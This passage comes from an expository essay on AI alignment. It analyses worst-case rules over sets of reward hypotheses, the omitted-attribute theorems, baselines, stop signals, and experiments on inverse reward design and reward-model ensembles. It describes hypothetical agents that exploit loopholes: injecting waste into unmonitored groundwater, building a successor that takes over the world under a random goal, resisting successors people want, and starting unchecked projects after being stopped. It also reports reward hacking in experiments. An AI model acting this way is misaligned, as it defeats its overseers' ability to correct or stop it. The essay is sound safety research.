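At first the true utility rises along with the lowest score, so an early check wouldn't reveal the problem. The true utility peaks at ten units each and drops below its starting value when *z* is about 2.7. Between the last two rows, the lowest score rises by only about 0.003 while the true utility falls without limit. A status quo baseline doesn't prevent this. If the agent starts at the ideal division and measures scores from there, the move to 15, 15 and 0 scores +0.41 under both hypotheses. If the designer adds ln *z* to the set, the agent chooses ten units each.

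The damage depends on the shape of the true utility. If it were *x* + *y* + *z*, splitting the resource 15, 15 and 0 would be as good as any other split. If it were the sum of the three square roots, the agent would get 7.75 instead of the best possible 9.49, a limited loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact conditions for an unlimited loss. First, for any level of utility *u*, the physically possible states worth at least *u* to the person must form a compact set, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes the true utility below *u*, however low *u* is. The example with logarithms meets both conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of an amount.

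The proof resembles that of the first theorem. Among the states worth at least *u*, one scores highest on the robot's objective. From that state, the robot can score higher by lowering the unmentioned attribute further and raising a mentioned one. Any state that scores higher is worth less than *u*, so a robot that keeps approaching the highest possible score must end up in states worth less than *u*.

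Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. The true utility is the sum of the attributes, so the best ranking has 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to optimise only ad revenue and engagement quality. It ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The squares limit the loss here, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

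A real agent may also care somewhat about things that its evaluation misses. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model such an agent by adapting a result from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang's agent is driven partly by its evaluation and partly by the designer's real goals, so it puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out but doesn't necessarily abandon it. Suppose the 30 units are effort, the true utility is the sum of the square roots, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real goals. It divides its effort 13.3, 13.3 and 3.3, and the true utility is 9.13, not far below the best possible 9.49.

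Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one aspect of quality, ten tools give 55 aspects and a hundred give 5,050. Designers who can evaluate five aspects per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with ten tools but only 10 per cent with a hundred. These figures treat every aspect as equally important, so the loss of value could be much smaller than the loss of coverage. Even so, a hypothesis set that is good enough for one agent may not be good enough for a successor with more tools.

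### Ways to protect what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe conditions under which the loss doesn't occur. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain on the objective is a real gain. With only the river and air hypotheses, a factory agent that had to leave the groundwater alone would treat the waste. But a designer who knew to protect the groundwater could have added a hypothesis about it. A ban on changing anything unmentioned would avoid the need for a list, but treatment uses a unit of energy, so the ban would rule that out too and the agent would do nothing.

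They also consider letting the person check on the robot at regular intervals and replace its objective or switch it off. This alone doesn't guarantee any benefit, because between two checks the robot might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. A person who plans for the worst should therefore switch the robot off immediately, which yields a gain of zero.

The result is better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise the mentioned ones. The person should then mention the attributes that matter most at the margin. In the example with logarithms, suppose the objective can mention only two uses and the robot starts at 5, 5 and 20. An extra unit is worth most in the first two uses, so the person mentions those and stops the robot when all three uses have ten units. This works as long as the robot changes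 the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its objective. If the robot can also hold unmentioned attributes fixed, the person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly mentioning the attributes that matter most and least at the margin.

These results limit how many attributes the person can include in the objective, but not how many they know about. To choose the right ones, the person must know how much every attribute matters in the current state, including those they leave out. The method therefore helps a designer who can't write down every attribute at once, but not one who is unaware of an attribute such as groundwater.

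### How much information a safe objective needs

The bound that Marklund and colleagues put on the information in a safe objective is also relevant to coverage. Their version for outcomes that are simply safe or unsafe and their general version are both 1/*p* times the same expression in *V* and *q*, called *D* here. In the general version, the true reward of an outcome can be anything from −1 to 1, and *V* is the average reward below which they call the result catastrophic. *q* is the average true reward that a highly capable agent would produce by optimising an objective unrelated to the true reward, plus half the standard deviation. They expect *q* to be close to zero and *V* to be well above it, which makes *D* large. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these chances.

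They set *V* no higher than the reward from the best policy that someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there. But a superintelligent robot with a random network as its objective would do everything it could to produce the images that the network scores highly, and the world might end up unrecognisable.

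Their proof for a simple case shows why the number of bits required is multiplied by 1/*p*. They sort the outcomes at random into 1/*p* groups and suppose that only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the objective has to pick out a good outcome in every group. Each group requires *D* bits, and these add up because information about one group doesn't help with the others.

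The theorem assumes that the objective carries no extra information about the environment, that the rewards of different outcomes or clusters are unrelated, and that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. The last assumption could fail if people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, because the attainable outcomes would then tend to be better than average.

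Marklund and colleagues don't apply the bound to worst-case rules, but we can infer from their definitions when it would apply. The pointwise minimum of the hypotheses is an ordinary reward function, so the bound applies to it if the designer writes the hypotheses without knowing the particular environment and doesn't measure scores from a baseline. A description of the hypothesis set must then contain at least as many bits as the bound requires.

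The designer needs all those bits to get a floor high enough to be useful, although including the true utility can take very few. For example, the designer could include every function that scores outcomes from −1 to 1, which takes one sentence to describe and certainly includes the true utility. But the pointwise minimum of all those functions is −1 for every outcome, so the floor is −1 and the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. In the model, it breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the results that is unrelated to what the designer wants, so it could do anything.

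Taking the minimum after averaging doesn't avoid the bound either. In an appendix, Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent does at least as well on average if it replaces its objective with the expected true reward, given everything the objective reveals about the true reward. The same reasoning applies to any rule that uses a hypothesis set to choose among the attainable results, so a more cautious rule can't make up for information missing from the set.

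The theorem no longer applies if the objective includes a status quo baseline, which subtracts a constant from each reward function. Subtracting a constant from a single reward function doesn't affect the agent's choice, but with several hypotheses the constants affect which one is lowest. They depend on what would happen if the agent did nothing, which is a fact about the environment, and the theorem assumes that the objective contains no such information.

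If we again use the set of all possible functions but score each one relative to doing nothing, any plan with different results from doing nothing has a negative expected score under some function. An agent using the original worst-case rule will therefore do nothing. Marklund and colleagues would count this result as safe, although the designer has communicated almost nothing about what they value. The baseline works because the researchers' model already assumes that doing nothing is much better than a typical attainable outcome.

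However, this guarantees safety only by keeping the agent idle. To do anything useful, the agent needs a smaller set of hypotheses that all favour some change, and its safety then depends on what those hypotheses omit. The factory's agent measured all its scores from the baseline and still injected the waste.

Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises. In their model, the agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then multiplies the probability of each policy by e^(*λs*), where *s* is the policy's expected score and *λ* is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, optimising some objective with some positive *λ* does better on average than the starting point, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Their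 proof uses an objective that is a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. With gentle optimisation, the noise cancels out on average and the faint copy still helps.

The factory shows a similar effect. Suppose the agent starts by picking one of the five plans at random, which gives an average true utility of −5.8, and uses the lowest score under the river and air hypotheses as its objective. With *λ* at 0.07, the average rises to −5.1, mainly because the agent dumps and burns less often. With *λ* at 0.2, the average falls to −6.3 because the agent injects the waste more than half the time, and it approaches −12 as *λ* grows. So a little optimisation helps even though groundwater is missing from both hypotheses. But the average never gets above zero, so doing nothing would be better. The theorem also proves only that a suitable *λ* exists, and a designer who can't measure the true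 utility may not be able to find it.

### Building a set that includes what matters

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agrees that coverage is necessary but thinks he can get it by definition. He would define the true utility as the output of a process that infers people's preferences from observations of them, using explicit assumptions about what those observations reveal. The set of everything the process could produce would then include the true utility. He says this set must be large enough that its designers are confident they haven't missed anything, but that they don't have to foresee every problem as long as the process will detect problems when they arise.

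This works only if the assumptions lead to something people would endorse. If the process learns only how residents react to dirty rivers and dirty air, its output may omit groundwater, and calling that output the true utility won't keep the wells safe. The agent must also be able to find the minimum over a massive set of utility functions, and some useful plan must score above zero under every one of them. Demski says he may not have fully absorbed Armstrong's point, but he suspects that looking for methods that don't rely on coverage is more robust. One reason is that designers may have to work without such a large set. Another is that humans don't exactly have a utility function, so there may be no true one for the set to contain.

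Another approach is to expand the set as the agent's understanding of the world changes. When the factory's agent works out how to inject waste underground, it could notice that the plan affects groundwater, which no hypothesis covers. It could then add one hypothesis in which the effect is bad and another in which it is good. Injection scores −12 under the first and 28 under the second. Its lowest score is therefore −12, so the agent treats the waste instead.

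This requires the agent to recognise the effect and expand the set before it acts. An agent whose model of the world only records that the waste has left the site couldn't recognise the effect. A poor score wouldn't prompt it to look more closely either, since injection scores 8 under both original hypotheses. And if Wang and Huang are right about how quickly new aspects of quality multiply, an agent with many tools would have to expand the set very often.

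Demski expects hypotheses fitted to the same human judgments to overlap. This overlap might also help when none of the hypotheses is exactly right, although he adds that it "doesn't seem quite helpful enough".

For every policy the agent might choose, the worst-case rule needs at least one hypothesis that overrates it by no more than some small amount *e*. The true value of the chosen policy is then at least *g* − *e*, where *g* is the lowest expected score that any hypothesis gives it. Different hypotheses can meet this condition for different policies, and they can be wrong in other ways. But the condition has to hold for the policies the agent rates highest, which may be unlike anything people have judged before.

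Suppose the factory's designer has judged plans N, A, B and D accurately. The function output + river + air matches all four judgments exactly, but gives injection a score of 8 when its true value is −12. The function that also counts groundwater fits them equally well, because none of the four plans affects groundwater. A method that favours simpler functions will therefore leave groundwater out. Several models trained on the same data can share this kind of omission, and then taking the lowest of their scores won't help.

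Another commenter is more hopeful about combining measures. He imagines an AI whose designers mistakenly think that endorphins are all people want, so it aims to fill the universe with rats on happy drugs. He suggests adding a second measure of well-being that has to be raised in a different way. A plan that really makes people's lives better will tend to raise both measures, while a plan that exploits one may not raise the other. Under the worst-case rule, a single measure that can't rise without a real improvement is enough to block every fake improvement. But the designer has to find such a measure, and it has to remain reliable when a very capable agent optimises it.

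Demski points out that even if every plausible hypothesis gives an unfamiliar plan a better score, those scores deserve less trust because the plan is unfamiliar. One response is to restrict the agent to plans that resemble known behaviour, which doesn't require a list of features. A participant in the discussion suggests instead that the agent should look for missing hypotheses. He imagines that someone caring for a pet alien thinks of an unusual way to make it extremely happy. Before trying the idea, they should look for a theory of the alien's needs that fits everything they have observed but implies that the idea would kill it. He says that if they can't think of such a theory and one turns out to be true, they "probably aren't super smart".

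In the factory, the agent would look for a function that matches the judgments of N, A, B and D but gives injection a low score. A function that counts all three harms does this. But the search would succeed for any new plan, because there is always a function that matches every past judgment and gives the new plan a score of −1,000. An agent that treated all these functions as plausible would never try anything new. It therefore needs a standard of plausibility that admits groundwater harm without admitting an objection to everything unfamiliar.

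## Loopholes in the baseline, the units and the minimum itself

Even if the designer finds that standard and the hypothesis set contains the true utility, the floor holds only on average, relative to a predicted status quo, and in units the designer had to choose. The agent may also keep following the rule when people want to replace it or switch it off.

### A wrong prediction of the status quo

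The agent scores each plan relative to what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Let *b* be the true utility of doing nothing and *b′* the agent's prediction of it. If the agent correctly predicts the results of its chosen plan, the plan's true utility is at least *b′* + *g*, where *g* is the plan's lowest score. The guaranteed gain over doing nothing is therefore *g* − (*b* − *b′*), which falls by one unit for each unit by which the agent underestimates *b*.

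Suppose the factory's designer has listed all eight combinations of harms, so coverage holds. The agent wrongly believes that if it does nothing, the workers will dump the waste in the river. It has also found a way to dump the same waste that raises output from 10 to 11. This plan adds one unit of output and no harm compared with the status quo the agent predicts, so it scores +1 under all eight hypotheses. Treating the waste would yield six units less output than the dumping the agent expects, so it scores −6 under the hypothesis that counts output alone. The agent therefore dumps the waste, and the true utility is −9.

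This is a nearest unblocked strategy in the strict sense. The rule blocks dumping as long as the baseline is a clean river, but a false belief about the workers allows almost the same plan again. The opposite error does less damage here. If the agent believes the workers would treat the waste, doing nothing looks as good as treating it, and the factory may stand idle.

*High impact from low impact* describes a way to induce such an error on purpose. The designers want to destroy an asteroid with a laser, but their two AIs avoid any large impact. They ask one AI for the laser's x-coordinate and the other for the y-coordinate, and have each assume that the other's signal will be scrambled. Each AI concludes that the laser will miss anyway, so it gives the correct coordinate, and the laser hits. The post also warns that an AI could build another agent that behaves well if the assumption is true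 and "completely crazily" if it is false. A rule that looks only at the assumed world would not penalise the plan for this.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* describes one way to make the baseline more definite. A new AI's source code is sent through a wire, where a chance event occasionally erases it, and "what if the code was erased" replaces "what if this AI did not exist". The AI doing the calculation has to locate that event in its model of the world and predict what people would do if no code arrived, since they might send it again.

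An agent can favour odd plans even when the baseline is accurate. Taylor et al. (2016) discuss measures of impact that compare the results of an agent's policy with those of doing nothing. An agent that has to build a house with little impact might build it and then stop the owner from moving in, because the owner's new life would count as an impact. The worst-case rule can lead to the same plan when hypotheses disagree. If a finished house scores 5 under two hypotheses, and moving in adds 3 under one but subtracts 3 under the other, keeping the owner out has a lowest score of 5, while letting the owner move in has a lowest score of 2. This small change to the obvious plan avoids the loss under the second hypothesis and leaves no one worse off than under the status quo, but it makes the house useless.

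### Trading one hypothesis against another

The agent that didn't know which of three towns it was in used a different harmful plan in each, but only because treatment was unavailable. With larger gains, a combination of harmful plans can beat treatment. Suppose there are two equally likely towns and two hypotheses. In each town, some plan gains 20 under one hypothesis and loses 10 under the other, with the hypotheses reversed between towns. Using each town's plan gives an expected score of 5 under both hypotheses, which beats treatment's 4. Designers who know which town they are in can see which hypothesis the agent's plan does badly under there, and they lose 10 if that hypothesis is true.

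Telling the agent where it is and making it calculate every expected score from that information is an incomplete remedy. Designers can't write down everything they remember, and an agent with all the relevant facts may still fail to work out what they imply. Until it identifies the town, it can make the same trade as an agent that received no information.

Telling the agent more at the start also makes it harder for it to learn what people value, because it can benefit from a report it is waiting for but not from one it already has. In the earlier example, an agent that planned to follow the inspector's report scored at least 7.1. Suppose instead that she has already reported that the river matters, and the designers include this in the agent's starting information. Burning scores 9 if she is right and −11 if she is wrong. The rule doesn't weight the hypotheses, so her report can't make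 one count for more than the other, and the agent treats the waste for a score of 4.

The agent can benefit from the inspector only by accepting a loss when she is wrong in return for a gain when she is right. This is also a trade across possible worlds, but one the designers want. The pointwise minimum prevents both kinds of trade because it scores burning at −11 whatever the inspector reports. Using it would keep the agent from being misled by the towns, but also from learning from the inspector.

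An agent that knows exactly where it is can exploit the same loophole by randomising. In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) sketches a scheme meant to keep an agent's side effects small. One AI, which wants *u* to be high and some unknown function *v* to be low, designs an agent to pursue *u*. Another AI, which mainly wants *v* to be high, can veto the design. The resulting agent should therefore neither raise nor lower *v* much, whatever *v* is. A commenter pointed out that the first AI could get round this by building a successor that takes over the world in pursuit of a randomly drawn goal, with the odds set so that the expected value of almost every *v* stays the same. The goal drawn would very probably be one that humans don't share.

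The worst-case rule has the same weakness if it averages before taking the minimum. Suppose a successor picks one of ten hypotheses at random and optimises the world for it. Utility rises by 100 under the chosen hypothesis and falls by 10 under each of the others. The expected score is (100 − 9 × 10)/10 = 1 under every hypothesis, so the agent prefers this plan to doing nothing, although the true utility falls by 10 nine times out of ten. The plan combines ten takeovers that the agent would reject individually, so it is also a nearest unblocked strategy. The floor still holds, but only for the average. Designers who care about more than the average need the pointwise minimum or an explicit limit on risk.

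### The units of each hypothesis

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change which gambles an agent prefers, so the designer can write the same hypothesis in any units. The choice of units does not affect whether a plan beats the status quo, because rescaling does not change a score's sign. But it can change which of several acceptable plans the agent chooses.

Suppose the factory's agent has two acceptable plans, ordinary treatment and a slower process that also cleans the town's air. The designer has two hypotheses and expresses the first in units a third as large, which triples its scores.

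| Plan | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Lowest | First hypothesis, tripled | Lowest after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Slower treatment | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The agent switches from ordinary to slower treatment, although their ranking under each hypothesis is unchanged. If the first hypothesis is true, the designer loses a quarter of the benefit because the notation changed.

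The designer could standardise the units by giving the best available plan under each hypothesis a score of 1. The agent's choice would then depend on plans it doesn't use. If it doesn't randomise between plans, it would first choose the slower process, which scores 0.75 and 1 under the two hypotheses, over ordinary treatment, which scores 1 and 0.44. Suppose it then discovers a plan worth 12 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, in the original units. Under the first hypothesis, the slower process now scores 0.25 and ordinary treatment 0.33. The agent switches to ordinary treatment and doesn't use the new plan, because the new plan's lowest score is only 0.11.

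Neither change lets a forbidden plan through, so this fault is separate from the nearest unblocked strategy problem. It matters most to designers who want the agent to be useful as well as avoid harm, because who benefits then depends on how the hypotheses are compared, and nobody has justified that comparison.

### The hypothesis that is hardest to improve

The baseline starts every hypothesis at zero, so the agent won't focus entirely on one that would otherwise have started with a much lower score than the others. But some hypotheses may be much harder to raise above zero, and the agent will spend more of its effort on those.

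For example, suppose a unit of effort raises the score under an easy hypothesis by 1, or under a hard one by 0.1. The worst-case rule equalises the two scores, so the agent puts ten times as much effort into the hard hypothesis as the easy one. If the hard hypothesis is a mistake, the agent wastes about 91 per cent of its effort.

The discussion of *Value stability and aggregation* raises a related worry that when utilities are added together, an error in one can drastically change the total. If a bug makes one ordinary person's happiness count for far more than everyone else's, an AI maximising the sum will serve that person. Maximising the minimum avoids this error, since an inflated score is never the lowest, but a hypothesis that wrongly gives almost every outcome a low score can determine the minimum.

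One suggestion is to replace the minimum with a soft minimum, such as the parameter-*k* formula, which lies between an average and a strict minimum. The results with equal weights are below.

| Rule | Effort on easy hypothesis | Effort on hard hypothesis | Easy score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | 2.7 | 27.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Soft minimum, *k* = 1 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
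| Soft minimum, *k* = 0.1 | 23.7 | 6.3 | 23.7 | 0.6 |
| Average | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A softer minimum (a smaller *k*) sets a weaker limit on how badly the agent's chosen plan can score. Doing nothing has a soft minimum of zero, so the chosen plan's soft minimum is at least zero. It follows from the formula that the plan can't score below −(1/*k*) ln(1/*w*) under a hypothesis with weight *w*. When *w* is one half, this limit is −0.7 if *k* is 1 and −6.9 if *k* is 0.1. The designer could also let *k* grow with the agent's resources, so that a weak agent would behave almost as if it were averaging and a powerful one would come close to the strict rule.

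In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) designed a set of soft maximin functions based on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes an early result in which an agent solved BreakableBottles, a common toy problem for low-impact AI, faster with a "conservative but flexible" trade-off. This result is encouraging about speed but is little evidence about mistaken hypotheses.

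Another option is to give each goal diminishing returns, so that once the agent has enough of one, it turns to the others. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* recommends this for agents with several goals. The logarithm is a convenient choice. An agent that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its scores splits its effort evenly in this example, which gives scores of 15 and 1.5. Changing a hypothesis's units only adds a constant to the sum, so it doesn't affect the choice. The floor also remains, because a logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero. But the number of hypotheses now matters. Five near-copies of the hard hypothesis would together get five-sixths of the effort, whereas the strict minimum ignores copies.

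The strict minimum also ignores improvements in any score that isn't the lowest. If one plan scores 4 under both hypotheses and another scores 4 and 40, the rule ranks them equally. *Subagent perfect minimax* gives a similar example with uncertainty about the environment instead of values. An agent receives a dollar with unknown probability *p*, and can then take another dollar or refuse it. If it takes the second dollar only when it didn't receive the first, it gets exactly one dollar. If it always takes the second dollar, it expects 1 + *p* dollars, but in the worst case, *p* = 0, it also gets one dollar, so the rule ranks the two policies equally. Breaking ties by the next-lowest score is a simple repair. This problem and the crowding-out of easy hypotheses are both faults in how the rule distributes benefits, and neither involves a substitute for a forbidden plan.

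### Successors and stop signals

Suppose the agent's set contains the river and air hypotheses, and the agent predicts that people will learn that air harm doesn't matter and then build a successor that burns the waste. The agent's rule still includes the air hypothesis, under which burning scores −11, so the agent seems to have a reason to stop the successor or make it care about the air.

The reply is that the status quo already includes people building the successor. If the agent blocks the successor and treats the waste instead, the score rises by 15 under the air hypothesis but falls from 9 to 4 under the river hypothesis. The lowest score relative to the baseline is therefore −5, so the agent leaves the successor alone.

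This protection covers only successors whose utility function is in the set. Suppose people come to care about noise, which no hypothesis includes, and plan a successor that will close the factory at night. If this reduces output by three units, blocking the successor scores +3 under every hypothesis, so the agent will try to block it. If coverage held, blocking it would also be an improvement by the true utility function. But people are most likely to want a successor with an unlisted utility function when they have discovered that coverage has failed, and the same omission then leads the agent to resist that successor. Protection also depends on the baseline, because an agent that underestimates the chance that people will build a good successor will underestimate what they lose when it interferes.

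Agents that learn values from people have a similar problem. Taylor et al. point out that an agent has a reason to treat its operators carefully while it thinks only they know the right objective, but loses that reason once it becomes confident in a wrong one.

A stop signal raises a different difficulty. Designers who want the agent to pursue a particular goal *u* cautiously could have it maximise

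*ε* × E[ *u* ] + (lowest expected score in the set)

where *ε* is a small positive number. Doing nothing scores zero on both terms, so the lowest expected score of the chosen policy can't be below −*ε* × E[ *u* ]. Suppose *u* is output, *ε* is 0.1, treatment is unavailable, and a new plan has an output of 10 and a river harm of 10.5. Its lowest score is −0.5 and its total is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent goes ahead. (If *ε* were 0.01, it would refuse.)

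People then realise that output was the wrong goal and press the stop button. If the agent treats this as evidence against *u*, it may stop pursuing output. But it has already lowered the score under the river hypothesis, and the best way to raise the lowest score may be to start repairing the river. People wanted the agent to shut down, but it is now carrying out a new project they haven't checked. The bound on the loss is little comfort, because it relies on calculations by a system they no longer trust. This isn't a nearest unblocked strategy, since the agent starts the project because the rule gives no special value to stopping, and not as a substitute for its old plan.

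Other designs deal with such incentives directly. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes an AI guarded by a person who can blow it up. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the guard, so he proposes making it indifferent to being blown up. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applies the idea to agents that learn their values, which would otherwise have a motive to manipulate what they will learn. Taylor et al. (2016) wanted an agent with no incentive to cause or prevent a change in its objective, but with an incentive to preserve its ability to change. They found that the available methods still left "much to be desired". The worst-case rule discourages interference with a change only when that interference would reduce utility under some hypothesis in its set.

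## Experiments with several candidate reward functions

Researchers have tested versions of the worst-case rule on simulated robots and, more recently, on language models. They usually generated the hypothesis set instead of writing it by hand. The set contained several reward functions that fit the same evidence, and the agent maximised the lowest of them. These experiments show which omissions such a set catches or misses.

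### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced the earliest of these methods in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. Because she wrote it for a particular training environment, it is strong evidence of what she wants there but weak evidence elsewhere.

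In their model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let *w* be the true weights and *w′* the weights the designer writes down. The agent assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If *f* is the list of average feature counts that *w′* produces there, the probability of her writing *w′* is proportional to e^(*βw·f*), where *w·f* is the true reward for that behaviour and *β* measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *w*:

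P(*w* | *w′*) ∝ P(*w*) × e^(*βw·f*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here P(*w*) is the agent's prior and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward she could have written. To calculate *Z* exactly, the agent would have to solve a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling some of the alternatives or by treating the written reward as if it were *β* demonstrations of good behaviour.

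Suppose two candidates for *w* agree about grass and dirt, but one gives lava a weight of 0 and the other a weight of −10. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava count in *f* is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The exponential term and *Z* are then the same for both candidates, so her written reward doesn't change the odds between them. The agent learns how she values grass and dirt but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

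The agent next samples a set of weights from this distribution as its hypotheses and picks the route with the highest reward under the least favourable weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried taking the minimum once for the whole route and separately for each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, like the pointwise minimum, but it was substantially more robust in their tests. They suggest that this is because the agent has only a limited sample. With the stepwise minimum, one hypothesis can penalise lava and another can penalise some other danger, whereas the minimum for a whole route needs a single hypothesis that penalises both. If each sampled lava weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that none of ten samples will penalise lava is only about one in a thousand.

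The choice of baseline matters here too. The researchers measured rewards against three baselines: the starting square, the average behaviour in training, and the other available routes. Average training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar.

### A robot that encounters lava

Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also contained 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten to consider. The researchers compared how often the robot entered lava with how often a robot that took the written reward literally did.

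The test had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a feature for every type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed on all the training terrain, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor could head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treated either sensor as the one the designer might have meant, so it went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

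The other two versions had no feature for lava. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned a reward to each label.

Inverse reward design substantially outperformed the literal robot, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates only in a bar chart. The results with raw numbers were about as good as those with a lava feature. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method, because the classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels and there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square as a target.

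The designer had left lava out of her reward, but the robot could still avoid it because the features it already had distinguished lava from other terrain. Even without a specific lava feature, the 50 numbers were unusual on lava squares, and some reward functions that fitted the training behaviour gave those numbers a low score. The researchers warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the agent considers some reward function close to the true one. For example, if the robot knew only the colour of each square, probably no weighted sum of the colour values would come close.

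The same applies to the factory. Suppose the agent records groundwater quality, but no plan in its training affected groundwater. Inverse reward design would leave the weight on groundwater quality uncertain, so the agent would probably reject injection even if nobody had listed groundwater as a concern. As before, this wouldn't help an agent that records only whether the waste has left the site.

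### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often learn the reward from people by showing them pairs of answers, asking which they prefer, and training a network called a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training continues for too long, the scores keep rising but the answers get worse, a form of reward hacking known as overoptimisation.

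An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, and it can serve as a hypothesis set. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests whether taking the lowest score in an ensemble prevents overoptimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) looks for the errors that ensembles miss.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
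|---|---|---|
| Language model optimised | 1.4 billion parameters | 770 million parameters for summaries; a small PaLM 2 model for dialogue |
| Size of each reward model | 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion | 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion |
| Members in the ensemble | Usually 5 | 5 |
| How members differ | Random seed in fine-tuning | Random seed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning |
| Source of training labels | A 7-billion-parameter reward model | People |
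| Stand-in for the true utility | The same 7-billion-parameter model | A larger reward model and a separate language model acting as judge |

Coste and colleagues gave each answer the lowest of its five scores (the pointwise minimum). They compared this with the average score, and with the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores. They optimised both by best-of-*n* sampling, where the language model writes *n* answers and the program returns the one with the highest score, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

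With best-of-*n* sampling, taking the minimum score prevented overoptimisation even when *n* was 12,500 and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when labels were wrong. All three ways of combining the scores improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with the wrong labels included.

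With reinforcement learning, optimising the minimum score across several reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers considerably worse.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models in the ensemble disagreed. When they trained the language model on the average score with correct labels, the variance between the reward models nearly tripled. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the variance rose by a factor of about 2.5, but by only about 20 per cent when the reward included a penalty for disagreement. This supports the worry raised under Demski's post that an agent maximising an average will drift towards plans on which the hypotheses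 disagree.

The experiment couldn't test for an omission shared by the reward models and their judge, because the same 7-billion-parameter model provided both the training labels and the final measure of quality. Anything that matters to people but doesn't affect that model's scores was missing from both.

### Errors that all the members share

Pretraining teaches a language model general patterns from a large collection of text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular task. Ensemble members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed all start from the same pretrained model, so they inherit its sensitivity or insensitivity to particular features of text.

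To get more varied ensemble members, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds and samples of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For example, the largest ones predicted people's preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

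When the largest reward models were used to choose between summaries, an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the unoptimised language model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for the average single reward model. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Taking the minimum score was generally worse, although it was slightly better than averaging when smaller reward models judged summaries.

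Before taking a minimum, the researchers had to solve a version of the baseline problem. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to its scores for all the answers to a prompt without affecting its predictions. If each model adds a different constant, the lowest score is meaningless. The researchers therefore added a training term that pushed the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

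The ensembles failed to prevent several kinds of reward hacking:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data.
- When trained for summary quality, the language model wrote summaries twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source also doubled.
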